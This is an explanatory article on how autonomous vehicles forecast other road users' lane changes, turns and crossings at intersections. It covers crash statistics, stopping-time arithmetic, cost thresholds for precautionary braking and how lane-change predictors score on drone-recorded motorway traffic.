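# Anticipating lane changes, turns and crossing traffic: what autonomous vehicles can forecast, and what it does for safety at intersections

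## What an autonomous vehicle has to foresee at an intersection

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that a computer drives for some or all of a trip, using cameras, radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). At an intersection, its path crosses other people's, and it has to act before it knows what they will do. An oncoming driver may go straight or turn, and a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or stay there. The vehicle's sensors can measure where these people are and how fast they are moving, but it has to infer what they will do next. Engineers call this inference prediction or forecasting, and they call the vehicle that makes the forecast the ego vehicle.

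Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem (2025), in *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions*, give the usual reasons why junctions are harder than open road: traffic interacts from many directions at once, vehicles do not clearly follow lanes, and human drivers differ from one another.

### From sensors to a decision

Most designs split the driving task into perception, prediction and planning. An unprotected left turn (a right turn where traffic drives on the left) involves all three. In this example, an autonomous vehicle has stopped in the middle of a four-way city junction, about to turn left. The light is green but there is no green arrow, so oncoming traffic has priority. A silver car is coming the other way, about three seconds away, with its right indicator flashing. A pedestrian stands at the kerb of the side street that the autonomous vehicle is waiting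 to enter.

Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects and their states, such as a car with its position, speed and heading, a person standing still, or a green light. The simulation model that Rahmani and colleagues built describes each vehicle at a given moment with four numbers (two coordinates, a heading and a speed), none of which represents an intention.

Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, point out that a system can find a traffic light and recognise its colour without knowing which manoeuvre it controls, since a large junction may show several signals for different lanes at once. They trained a model to output "go" or "stop" separately for going straight, turning left, turning right and making a U-turn, using a single forward-facing image. "Go" means only that the signal permits the manoeuvre, so in the scene above the correct output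 for a left turn is "go" even though the silver car is still approaching.

The ego vehicle has to predict what the silver car will do. If the silver car turns right, as its indicator suggests, it will enter the same side street as the ego vehicle, and if that street has two lanes, both cars can turn at once. If the driver forgot to cancel the indicator after the last bend, the silver car will go straight through the spot where the ego vehicle would be if it were turning. A predictor might use the indicator, the car's lane and whether it is slowing to estimate an 80% chance of a right turn and a 20% chance of going straight (illustrative numbers). It also has to forecast what the pedestrian will do.

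Planning then chooses the ego vehicle's own path and speed. Rahmani and colleagues divide this job further into two levels. The upper level searches for a drivable path through the junction and attaches target speeds to it. The lower level chooses steering and acceleration over a much shorter period, avoiding moving vehicles. Their model is for traffic studies and isn't the software of any particular car, but it gives a fair idea of what planning involves. In the scene, the planner has to compare turning now with waiting. A one-in-five chance of pulling out in front of a moving car is far too great a risk to take to save a few seconds, so the ego vehicle waits.

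The vehicle repeats this whole process several times a second, so half a second later it updates its probabilities based on whether the silver car has braked. The planner has to act without certainty, or the vehicle would sit in the junction until the light changed, with a queue behind it. It also can't act on every 80% forecast, because the vehicle would soon crash.

Errors at one stage carry over to the next. If a van in the opposite turning lane hides a motorcycle from the sensors (an occlusion), the perception stage doesn't detect the motorcycle, so the predictor can't forecast its movement. Some newer systems train one network to go from sensor data to driving commands with no separate prediction stage, but the same uncertainty about the silver car remains.

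### Anticipation and early recognition

A road user's manoeuvre intention is whether they are about to keep their lane, change lanes, turn or cross. Researchers mostly check a forecast against what the road user went on to do, so a driver who meant to change lanes but decided against it will usually count as having kept the lane.

Much of the confusion about how early machines can forecast a manoeuvre comes from failing to distinguish between predicting it before it starts and recognising it early, once it is under way. A lane change takes several seconds. Suppose a car ahead takes five. It begins to drift left at second zero, its wheels reach the lane marking at second two, and it settles in the new lane at second five. A predictor that reports "lane change" at second one gives a useful second of warning before the wheels reach the marking, but this is early recognition because the car was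 already moving sideways.

To anticipate a manoeuvre, an autonomous vehicle would have to predict it while the other car is still driving straight. It would have to rely on cues such as a slow lorry ahead of that car, a lane that ends in fifty metres, a gap alongside, or perhaps an indicator. These cues are weaker evidence than the manoeuvre itself, because many drivers in the same position stay in their lane.

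Early recognition relies on movement that has already happened, so it cannot give more warning than the manoeuvre's duration allows. Anticipation could in principle give more warning, but with more false alarms. A claim that a system "predicts lane changes two seconds ahead" means little unless the reader knows which event the two seconds are measured from, and whether the car had already started to drift when the system made the prediction.

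The boundary is less clear for other manoeuvres. Drivers slow down before turning right, but they also slow down when they notice a pedestrian, so somebody has to decide whether the slowing is part of the turn. The sign that a driver is about to run a red light is a failure to brake, so there is no opening movement to recognise.

### The conflicts, and how many people they hurt

Five kinds of conflict make up most of what an ego vehicle has to foresee at an urban junction.

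- **Left turn against an oncoming car.** The ego vehicle may be on either side of this one. When it turns, it must judge whether the oncoming car will go straight. When it goes straight, it must judge whether an oncoming driver will turn across its path.
- **Straight crossing paths.** Two vehicles meet at right angles, usually because one driver ran a red light or a stop sign or misjudged a gap. Speeds tend to be low at an all-way stop and much higher when somebody runs a light.
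- **Turning into another's path.** A car comes out of a side street and joins the ego vehicle's lane just in front of it.
- **Late lane change.** A driver close to the junction realises that the turning lane is the next one over, and cuts in.
- **A pedestrian or cyclist crossing**, often on the very street that a turning vehicle is entering.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study of Waymo's driverless taxis, sorts crashes into eleven groups.

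The official figures below are for US traffic, in which nearly every driver is human. In 2024, 39,254 people died on US roads, 22,905 of them in urban areas, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA estimates that about 36,640 people died in 2025, in its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026).

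Counts for intersections lag behind these totals. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which oversees road design and funding, says roughly a quarter of traffic deaths and half of traffic injuries each year occur at intersections. FHWA's *About Intersection Safety* gives 12,036 of 42,514 deaths in 2022, or 28%, including deaths in crashes at driveways. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* excludes driveways and counts vehicles instead of people, but its shares are similar, with 30% of the vehicles in fatal crashes and 55% of those in injury crashes at or near an intersection. Both sets of figures cover rural and urban intersections.

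Traffic signals do not eliminate the problem. About half of the vehicles in those intersection injury crashes were at junctions with signals. FHWA counts 4,204 deaths at signals in 2022. Of these, 1,272 involved somebody running a red light, up from 871 in 2018.

Matching the five conflicts to official categories is harder, because police forms were not made with prediction in mind. The nearest categories in NHTSA's 2023 data, for all locations and not only intersections, are these:

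| Category | Share in fatal crashes | Share in injury crashes | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle collision between vehicles | 18.7% | 29.4% | crashes |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 18.0% | 3.6% | crashes |
| Collision with a cyclist | 3.0% | 2.9% | crashes |
| Vehicle turning left | 8.3% | 13.9% | vehicles |
| Vehicle turning right | 1.0% | 3.4% | vehicles |
| Vehicle merging or changing lanes | 1.7% | 3.1% | vehicles |

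Angle collisions, in which one vehicle strikes another from the side or at an angle, include most crossing and turning conflicts. They kill more people than any other type of collision between motor vehicles. The National Safety Council estimates in *Type of Crash* that they killed about 8,400 people in 2024.

The left-turn row understates the share of crashes that involve a left turn, because it counts vehicles rather than crashes. When a left-turning car hits an oncoming one, the total includes both cars, though only one was turning. Dividing the 354,528 left-turning vehicles by the roughly 1.53 million injury crashes with one or two vehicles gives about 23%, or a little less if some crashes involved two left-turning vehicles. The same calculation for merging and lane changing gives about 5%. By this measure, a predictor that is good at lane changes but poor at turns is poorly suited to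 a city, though it might suit a motorway.

Pedestrians are a small part of injury crashes but a large part of fatal ones. Of the 7,080 pedestrians killed in 2024, 18% (nearly 1,300 people) died at intersections and 73% died away from them, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians*. The intersection share is higher for cyclists, at 30% of 1,103 deaths, or about 330, according to NHTSA's *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists*.

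These shares indicate the size of the intersection crash problem, not how much of it better forecasting could prevent. They include rear-end collisions in the queue for a light and crashes caused by drivers who were drunk or looking at a phone, which a vehicle that constantly monitors the road might avoid without sophisticated forecasting.

### What a forecast looks like, and how to score it

A forecast comes in one of two forms. The simpler is a label with a probability, such as "turn right, 80%". Researchers can score it easily because the car either turned right or did not. But it leaves out a lot that a planner needs, including when the car will turn and how wide it will swing.

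The other form is a trajectory forecast, a set of possible future paths, each with a probability. For the silver car this might be six paths, some curving into the side street at different speeds and some running straight on. The planner can compare these with the ego vehicle's intended path to find where both vehicles would be in the same place at the same time. Adding up the probabilities of the paths that curve right gives the probability of the label "turn right". The usual score for a path is its distance in metres from the one the car took. For the first second or so, a path that goes straight and a path that turns may lie close together, so a predictor can be only a metre out and still have the manoeuvre wrong.

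A predictor's probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. A planner that weighs risks depends heavily on calibration.

The two basic scores for predicted labels are recall and precision. Recall is the share of real manoeuvres that the predictor forecast, and precision is the share of its forecasts that came true. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passing cars change lane. If a predictor flags 60 cars and 40 of those change lane, its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%. A predictor with low recall fails to warn of many cars that cut in, while one with low precision makes the ego vehicle brake repeatedly for no reason, which annoys passengers and risks a rear-end collision.

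Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides both problems when the manoeuvre is rare. A predictor that always answered "keeps lane" would be 95% accurate on those 1,000 cars but would miss every lane change. Test results mean little without the base rate, which is the frequency of the manoeuvre in ordinary traffic, here 5%.

The traffic-light experiment by Zou and colleagues has real numbers of this kind, although it concerns the ego vehicle's own permissions and not other drivers' intentions. Their model gave the right go-or-stop answer 93.6% of the time, against 89.8% for a standard image classifier, a gap of under four points. But the classifier answered "go" in 32% of the cases where the truth was "stop", and their model did so in 14%. Recall for "stop" was therefore about 68% for one and 86% for the other. The published error rates imply that only about a quarter of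 the cases were "stop", which is how so large a difference in dangerous mistakes almost vanishes from the overall score. (Precision for "stop" works out at about 86% or 87% for both.)

All these scores also depend on the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead in time the predictor has to forecast. Forecasts generally get worse as the horizon grows. Researchers choose the horizon, and it is easily confused with the lead time, which is the warning a vehicle actually gets. If a predictor with a five-second horizon settles on "turns right" only one second before the silver car enters the junction, the lead time is one second, and the ego vehicle has only that long to respond.

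## How much time a forecast buys

Whether one second of lead time is enough depends mostly on speed. A car that has to stop covers some ground before its brakes take hold, and more while they slow it:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose sensing, computing and building up brake pressure take half a second, and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), it travels 5.6 m during the delay and 8.9 m while braking, for a total of about 14.5 m. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), the total is about 32 m, more than twice as far, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

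An extra second of warning gives a car travelling at 40 mph about 18 m more in which to stop. If the car starts to respond half a second too late to stop before an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 25 mph, or at about 35 mph if it is a full second late.

The lead time the car needs is its stopping distance divided by its speed. The table adds two gentler braking rates from *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2024), which classes braking as comfortable up to 0.89 m/s² and highly uncomfortable beyond 1.89 m/s².

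| Deceleration | To stop from 25 mph | To stop from 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² (hard) | 14.5 m, 1.3 s | 32 m, 1.8 s |
| 1.89 m/s² (uncomfortable) | 39 m, 3.5 s | 94 m, 5.2 s |
| 0.89 m/s² (comfortable) | 76 m, 6.8 s | 189 m, 10.5 s |

### When a fast reaction is enough

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is going straight through a green light at 40 mph while an oncoming driver waits to turn left across its path.

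If a predictor forecasts the turn when the ego vehicle is five seconds (89 m) from the conflict point, the ego vehicle can slow at the comfortable rate. It then arrives almost a second later than it would have, at 28 mph, and its stopping distance has fallen from 32 m to 18 m. If the other driver waits, slowing has delayed the passengers by about a second.

Now suppose there is no forecast, and the other car starts to turn when the ego vehicle is 2.5 seconds (45 m) away. The ego vehicle needs 32 m to stop, so it can do so with 13 m to spare. The stop is unpleasant for the passengers, but nobody is hurt. A forecast before the turn would have made the ride smoother.

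If the other car pulls out one second before the autonomous vehicle would reach it, a vehicle that only reacts will hit it at about 31 mph, assuming the other car is still in the way. A correct forecast half a second before the other car moved would cut the impact speed to about 19 mph, which could greatly reduce the harm to the people inside. A forecast that arrives in the last half-second before impact changes nothing, because the brakes would not start working in time.

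So a fast reaction is enough if the other road user's movement becomes visible while hard braking can still prevent a collision. The last moment to brake is 1.8 seconds before the collision would occur at 40 mph, and 1.3 seconds before at 25 mph. Simulations by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues gave similar figures. In them, a car with perfect forecasts approached a pedestrian who was crossing in plain view. The tests covered 100 walking speeds and 22 prediction horizons from zero to 20 seconds. A horizon of 0.8 seconds was enough to prevent every collision at 30 km/h, 1.2 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.6 seconds at 50 km/h.

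Longer horizons still reduced delay and improved comfort. At 50 km/h, the crossing pedestrian added 17.5% to the average travel time with a 1.8-second horizon but only 9.8% with an eight-second one, and comfort kept improving up to 15 seconds. Real forecasts get less accurate further into the future, so the gains at long horizons are an upper limit on what prediction could offer. The safety figures are more reliable, since it is fairly easy to predict where a walking pedestrian will be a second later, but they don't cover someone who steps out from behind a van.

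The warning time needed also depends on whether a human or an autonomous vehicle has to brake. *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018) reports that radio alerts to human drivers travelling at about 50 km/h came too late for them to stop if the alerts arrived three seconds or less before impact. By the formula above, an autonomous vehicle would need about 1.5 seconds.

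Half a second may be optimistic, though, because a computer has to confirm a detection before acting on it. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup braking system that monitors the strip of road the vehicle is about to drive through. The system usually waits for several lidar scans in a row to agree before it brakes, so that one noisy measurement doesn't stop the car. Each extra scan leaves less time for braking.

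### Why a left turn needs a longer forecast

When the ego vehicle is the one turning left, it has to commit itself much earlier. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours, gives the unprotected left turn the highest total safety load of them all. (The ranking comes from the catalogue's own scheme and not from crash counts.)

The length of the forecast depends on how long the turn takes. The National Academies' *Driver Behavior Study* filmed left turns at 30 sites in Texas, Arizona and New York, and timed 2,945 cars that started from a standstill. The average turn took 3.6 seconds across one opposing lane and 3.7 seconds across two, though site averages ranged from 2.9 to 6.7 seconds.

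Drivers want a gap in traffic that lasts longer than the turn itself. The critical gap is the one that drivers are as likely to accept as to refuse. A second National Academies study measured it using in-car cameras during everyday driving. Texas road designers use a fixed time allowance from TxDOT's *13.5.6 Case F-Left turns from the major road*. The last column below shows how far an oncoming car travels in each time at a steady 40 mph.

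| Measure | Time | Distance at 40 mph | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turn | 3.6–3.7 s | 64–66 m | National Academies, 30 sites |
| Slower turn (one standard deviation above average) | 4.7–5.1 s | 84–91 m | National Academies, 30 sites |
| Critical gap, by width of road | 4.3–5.1 s | 77–91 m | National Academies, 30 sites |
| Critical gap at signals, clear view | 6.4 s | 114 m | National Academies, in-car cameras |
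| Critical gap at signals, view blocked by an opposing car | 7.5 s | 134 m | National Academies, in-car cameras |
| Design allowance for a car | 5.5 s | 98 m | TxDOT |

The difference between clear and blocked views is within the margin of error. A left turn out of a side road needs more time, and the National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) allow 7.5 seconds. The simulated automated car in *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) collided whenever the gap was shorter than five seconds.

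A decision to turn therefore depends on a forecast of roughly four to six seconds, whereas an emergency stop requires a forecast of two seconds or less. The forecast can fail even when the oncoming driver does not intend to turn. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out when an oncoming car is 5.5 seconds away, and the other driver speeds up gently, by 1 m/s every second, to beat the lights. The car then arrives after 4.8 seconds, which leaves enough time for an average turn but not for one that takes 5.1 seconds.

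The silver car in the opening example was three seconds away. An average turn takes longer than that, so turning in front of the car would be safe only if it did turn right or slow down.

Reacting quickly helps less here. The ego vehicle can abandon the turn before its nose enters the opposing lane, but after that, stopping would leave it in the other car's path. In the 30-site study, cars took about 1.1 seconds on average to get fully out of their own lane and about 2.5 seconds more to clear the opposing side.

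### What a wrong forecast costs

Braking for a car that was never going to pull out usually causes only a jolt and a short delay, but a driver behind may not stop in time. Suppose the ego vehicle and a follower one second behind are both travelling at 40 mph, and the follower's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the ego vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² and the follower then brakes equally hard, the follower hits it at a closing speed of about 23 mph. If the ego vehicle had braked at 1.89 m/s² instead, the gap would still have been about 16 m when the follower started braking, and closing at only 6 mph.

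Steering in response to a wrong forecast can be worse than braking in response to one. If the ego vehicle swerves to pass behind a crossing car and that car stops halfway, the ego vehicle is now steering toward a car it might have missed by staying in its lane.

Neither mistake can be avoided altogether, so the planner needs a rule for how likely a collision must be before precautionary braking pays. Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, derived one. Let *p* be the probability of a collision if the vehicle does nothing, *M* the cost of a miss (a collision without braking) and *F* the cost of a false alarm (braking without need). Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, if it always prevents the collision and costs nothing when it was needed. Braking is the cheaper choice when

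*p* > *F* ÷ (*M* + *F*)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an example that Motro and colleagues use, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If it is a thousand times as bad, which seems more realistic when a false alarm means light braking and a miss might kill somebody, the threshold is about 0.1%. A vehicle that follows this rule will often brake unnecessarily. At a true probability of 9%, ten out of eleven interventions are needless but still justified under the rule.

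Timing changes both costs. An early forecast allows gentle braking, which makes *F* small and lowers the threshold. A late forecast requires hard braking, which makes *F* larger and may only reduce the severity of the crash. If braking removes just half the harm, *M* is halved in the formula and the 9% threshold rises to 17%. A forecast that is too uncertain to justify braking one second ahead can therefore be enough to justify it five seconds ahead.

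The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If the estimate of *p* is off by at most *e*, acting on it adds at most *e* × (*M* + *F*) to the expected loss. With an error of five percentage points and a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, that limit is about half the loss from one false alarm. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the limit is about 50 times the loss from one false alarm. Calibration matters most for small probabilities of very bad events, which is also where it is hardest to check.

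A low false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms, because harmless encounters are far more common than dangerous ones. Suppose a system brakes needlessly in 1% of harmless encounters and misses a quarter of avoidable collisions. If there were a thousand harmless encounters for every avoidable collision, it would brake needlessly about 13 times for each collision it prevented. The system would then do more good than harm only if a collision were more than about 13 times as harmful as a false alarm.

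Some planners avoid estimating *p* by preparing for the worst that others could do, which has costs of its own.

### Drivers who have not decided

A better predictor would reduce these errors, but it cannot detect a decision that a driver has not yet made. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula had 16 people drive through a simulated city. Each time a driver stopped to turn left, an oncoming car appeared four, five or six seconds away. Drivers went ahead of it in 47% of the 1,878 turns and waited in the rest.

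The drivers' choices fitted a model in which a driver gathers noisy evidence about the gap until there is enough to decide whether to go or stay. Larger gaps made going more likely, but because of the noise, the same driver could choose differently when facing the same gap again. Before the oncoming car appeared, the driver might have had a general leaning but could not have judged that particular gap. Near the critical gap, the best forecast is close to a 50% chance that the driver will go. Another simulator experiment, *Are you sure?* (2024), found that drivers' confidence in their left-turn decisions also depended on the size of the gap.

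Drivers decide quickly once they have the evidence they need. *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 19 drivers made 3,800 left turns in front of an oncoming car that they knew to be automated. They took about 0.6 seconds to decide to go. When the automated car appeared 4.5 seconds away at 40 mph, it therefore typically had nearly four seconds left after the driver decided to go, about twice what it would need for an emergency stop. For some of those turns, predicting the decision in advance would have been little better than guessing, but recognizing the turn promptly could still have prevented a crash.

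The same experiment showed that drivers respond to what the automated car does. When the car braked at 4 m/s² for one second and then sped up again, the odds that the driver would turn in front of it rose by about 65%. When it braked for two seconds, the odds were about four and a half times as high as at constant speed. When it accelerated for two seconds, the odds roughly halved. So an automated car that slows down because a driver might turn also makes the turn more likely, and its planner needs a separate probability of the turn for each action the car might take.

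Some drivers also seem to change their minds. When the automated car started 5.5 seconds away and braked for two seconds, most decisions to go came within the first second, but a smaller group came much later. In the best-fitting model, the late deciders had been leaning towards waiting until the car's braking led them to go. A prediction after one second that such a driver would stay could have matched the driver's leaning at the time and still turned out wrong.

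Drivers may not notice such signals from far away. In a simulated overtaking experiment reported in *In the driver's mind* (2024), an oncoming automated car braked at up to 5 m/s² for two seconds. The braking had no measurable effect on whether people overtook, probably because they could not see the change at that distance.

Drivers on real roads show signs of a similar response. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 ahead of a human driver. The median gap was 7.6 m in front of the Waymo car and 9.6 m in front of the others, and a difference of nearly 2 m remained when the speeds were similar. Drivers may have been taking advantage of a car they expected to give way, though the recordings can't show what they were thinking. The shorter gaps were less dangerous than they sound,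 because about nine in ten of the cars cutting in were going at least as fast as the Waymo car. Still, a predictor trained only on how people drive around each other would predict larger gaps than the autonomous vehicle actually gets.

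## Lane-change forecasts tested on recorded traffic

Researchers usually test a lane-change predictor on recordings of ordinary traffic. They give it the recording up to some moment, have it predict whether a particular car will change lanes in the next few seconds, and check the prediction against what the car did. No vehicle brakes or steers in response to the forecast, so the test measures how good the forecast is, not whether it would make driving safer.

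### Motorways filmed from above

Most of the results below come from two sets of German recordings, highD and exiD. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes traffic filmed by a camera drone hovering beside motorways at six sites around Cologne. Each recording covers about 420 m of road, and a vehicle stays in view for a median of 13.6 seconds. Software detected about 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours of video and tracked each one's position 25 times a second, with an average error below 3 cm. From above, vehicles don't hide one another, and drivers hardly notice the drone, so they drive normally.

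The exiD recordings were made with the same method at motorway entries and exits. They cover seven sites, more than 16 hours of traffic and 69,172 vehicles, according to *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (2023). Many drivers at these sites have to change lane because their ramp is ending or their exit is coming up.

Experimenters have to choose one instant to count as the lane change. De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, use the instant when the centre of the car crosses the lane line, which they call the most common definition. With a four-second horizon, they label every moment in the four seconds before a crossing to the left "left change", and likewise for the right. They label all other moments "keeps lane".

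The predictor forecasts whether a car will cross the lane line within four seconds, not exactly when. A car 0.2 seconds from the line counts as much as one 3.9 seconds away, so a good score at this horizon does not imply a long lead time.

The inputs are the car's speed and acceleration, along and across the road, and the distances and relative speeds of surrounding vehicles. A predictor trained on these files can't use turn signals.

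### One predictor, step by step

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) tests a method that estimates how likely a driver is to intend to keep the lane, change left or change right. For each frame, the method calculates a probability for each intention from 16 numbers. Four describe the car's own movement, and the other twelve are the distance and relative speed of six neighbouring vehicles, one ahead and one behind in the car's own lane and in each adjacent lane.

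The method is recursive, which means that it revises the previous frame's probabilities instead of starting afresh:

P(*I*ₜ | *O*₁…*O*ₜ) = (1 ÷ *Z*) × P(*O*ₜ | *I*ₜ) × Σ P(*I*ₜ | *I*ₜ₋₁) × P(*I*ₜ₋₁ | *O*₁…*O*ₜ₋₁)

*I* is the intention, *O* is the set of observations and *t* counts the frames. The last term is the probability from the previous frame. The term before it is the chance that an intention changes from one frame to the next, which the researchers estimated from counts in the data. The sum covers the three intentions the driver might have had one frame earlier. P(*O*ₜ | *I*ₜ) is how likely the new observations would be if the driver had a given intention, and *Z* scales the three results so they add up to one.

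Suppose the probabilities are 90% for keeping the lane, 8% for a left change and 2% for a right change (illustrative numbers). Drivers rarely change their intention in a twenty-fifth of a second. If the chance of switching to each of the other two intentions is 1%, the probability of a left change rises only to 8.8%. The new frame then shows the car drifting gently to the left. If, compared with lane keeping, such a drift is five times as common before a left change and a fifth as common before a right change, the probability of a left change rises to 33%. A second frame with the same drift raises it to 71%.

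Kılınç and colleagues estimated P(*O*ₜ | *I*ₜ) in two ways. The first models the typical observations for each intention as a blend of three multidimensional bell curves (a Gaussian mixture). The second uses boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Boosted trees give the probability of an intention given the observations, but the formula needs the reverse, so the researchers divide that probability by how common the intention was in the training data. *Z* then corrects the scale.

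In most of the tests, the filter used only the previous 0.4 seconds of data and started with a probability of one-third for each intention. It treats every frame as independent evidence, although consecutive frames, 0.04 seconds apart, are nearly identical. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions hold only approximately. Counting the same drift ten times could make the probabilities too extreme, which is one reason to check their calibration.

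### Accuracy from one second to six

The table shows the share of correct forecasts when half of the test moments came before a lane change. The last column gives results for the best network from De Cristofaro and colleagues, a transformer (the type of neural network that language models also use). That network was tested on different samples, so small differences between its results and the others mean little.

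| Horizon | Filter with boosted trees | Filter with Gaussian mixture | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 99.5% | 95.1% | – |
| 2 s | 99.2% | 98.0% | – |
| 3 s | 98.6% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 4 s | 95.2% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| 5 s | 91.8% | 80.0% | 87.8% |
| 6 s | 89.2% | 80.6% | 83.9% |

These scores are high, but Kılınç and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule that reports a lane change whenever the car's sideways speed exceeds a fixed threshold, ignoring neighbouring vehicles and earlier frames. The rule was clearly the worst method at horizons of three seconds or more, and it fell further behind as the horizon grew, but at one and two seconds the learned predictors had no such clear lead over it.

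The shape of a lane change explains why. Krajewski and colleagues describe the sideways movement with a smooth curve that starts and ends with no sideways speed. For a five-second lane change between lanes 3.75 m wide, that curve gives these figures:

| Time before the centre crosses the line | Distance already moved sideways | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 61 cm | 1.0 m/s |
| 2 s | 3 cm | 0.2 m/s |
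| 3 s | none | none |

At a one-second horizon, every car that is about to cross is already moving towards the line, so the task is only to recognise early a lane change that has already begun. At two seconds, most of the cars have started to move. The test includes cars that are still driving straight only beyond about two and a half seconds, which is roughly where the speed rule fails. The boundary is not sharp because lane changes vary in length. In *From Observation to Prediction*, Abouras and Elias (2026) had two drivers make 20 lane changes each on empty roads, and these took between two and six seconds.

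Measuring the warning time up to the moment the car's centre crosses the lane marking also makes the warning look longer than it is. On the same curve, the side of a car 1.8 m wide reaches the marking about 0.7 seconds earlier. A forecast made one second before the centre crosses therefore gives a vehicle in the next lane only about 0.3 seconds of warning before the other car starts to enter its lane.

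To see when the forecasts start to fail, De Cristofaro and colleagues plotted the transformer's correct and incorrect forecasts by how long before the crossing each was made. Errors began to build up between two and three seconds before the crossing. Training the transformer for a longer horizon did not change this.

Some lane changes can be forecast more than three seconds ahead. In the six-second test, the transformer caught 83% of the lane changes and wrongly flagged 15% of the lane-keeping moments. In the three-second test, it caught 96% of the changes. If it did equally well on the last three seconds of the longer test, it must have caught about 69% of the changes that were three to six seconds away. That is far more than the 15% it would have flagged by chance, so drivers show some sign of a lane change before they start to move over.

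Kılınç and colleagues found that data on neighbouring cars helped the boosted trees, mostly at the longer horizons. Even at four seconds the effect was small, and the forecast depended mainly on what the car itself was already doing. When the researchers replaced 80% of the neighbour readings with "no car there", average recall across the three classes fell only from 94.3% to 92.0%. When they hid the car's own movement as well, in a test of the Gaussian version, recall dropped to about 65%, though a filter covering the previous 3.2 seconds raised it to about 85%.

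### Forecasts that hold until the crossing

A forecast that switches from "left change" in one frame to "keeps lane" in the next is of little use to a planner. Accuracy doesn't measure this switching, because it scores each frame separately, so Kılınç and colleagues counted how often the label changed between consecutive frames. The filter was about as accurate as boosted trees that received the last ten frames at once, but it changed its label about a third less often.

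Their stricter test checked whether a forecast held until the car changed lanes. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the vehicles that kept their lane would trigger a false alarm at some point while in view. They then measured the lead time of each correct alarm from the first time the probability crossed the threshold, even if it dropped back at once, and again from the time it crossed the threshold and stayed above it until the car crossed the line.

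The filter offered no real benefit under the lenient measure of lead time. It did slightly better than the boosted trees with ten frames at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones, though no method caught many lane changes that early. Under the strict measure, the filter caught more lane changes than either alternative for required lead times of up to about three seconds. Just 0.2 seconds of memory made steady warnings a full second ahead much more common. Even unlimited memory lowered the boosted-tree version's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

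Differences in when timing starts may help explain why lead times reported in older studies ranged from 1.74 to 7.08 seconds. A predictor that keeps changing its forecast will eventually forecast the correct direction, and if timing starts at the first correct forecast, the measured lead time will be long. Lead times from different studies are therefore comparable only if the event, the timing rule and the false-alarm rate all match.

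### How often an alarm would be right in ordinary traffic

The tests described so far contained a much higher proportion of lane changes than real traffic does. Researchers balance their test sets this way because lane-keeping cases would otherwise greatly outnumber lane changes, but balancing has a large effect on precision.

At the four-second horizon, the best boosted-tree version of the filter predicted 94.4% of left changes and 90.8% of right changes, an average of 92.6%. It wrongly flagged 1.7% of lane-keeping moments. Out of 10,000 moments, half of them before a lane change, it would correctly flag 4,630 and wrongly flag 85, so about 98% of its alarms would be right.

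If only 2% of 10,000 moments come before a lane change, the same predictor flags 185 of those 200 moments, but also 167 of the other 9,800. Its precision is then about 53%, so nearly half of its alarms are false.

The 2% is an assumption, but the recordings give a better figure. Krajewski and colleagues counted just over 11,000 lane changes in 447 hours of driving, summed over all vehicles. The four seconds before each change add up to about 12 hours, or 2.7% of the total. This slightly overstates the share, because some cars changed lane less than four seconds after coming into view. Abouras and Elias prepared the same recordings in their own way, and their frame counts imply a share of 3.4%.

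| Share of moments within 4 s before a lane change | Basis | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Balanced test set | 98% |
| 3.4% | Frame counts by Abouras and Elias | 66% |
| 2.7% | Lane changes and hours in Krajewski and colleagues | 60% |
| 2% | Assumption | 53% |

A rate near 2.7% may hold beyond these six sites. Krajewski and colleagues also give figures for NGSIM, recordings that the US Department of Transportation made in 2005 and 2006 at two busy Californian motorways, and the same calculation gives 2.6% there. The average vehicle in NGSIM made more than four times as many lane changes as in highD, but it also stayed in view much longer.

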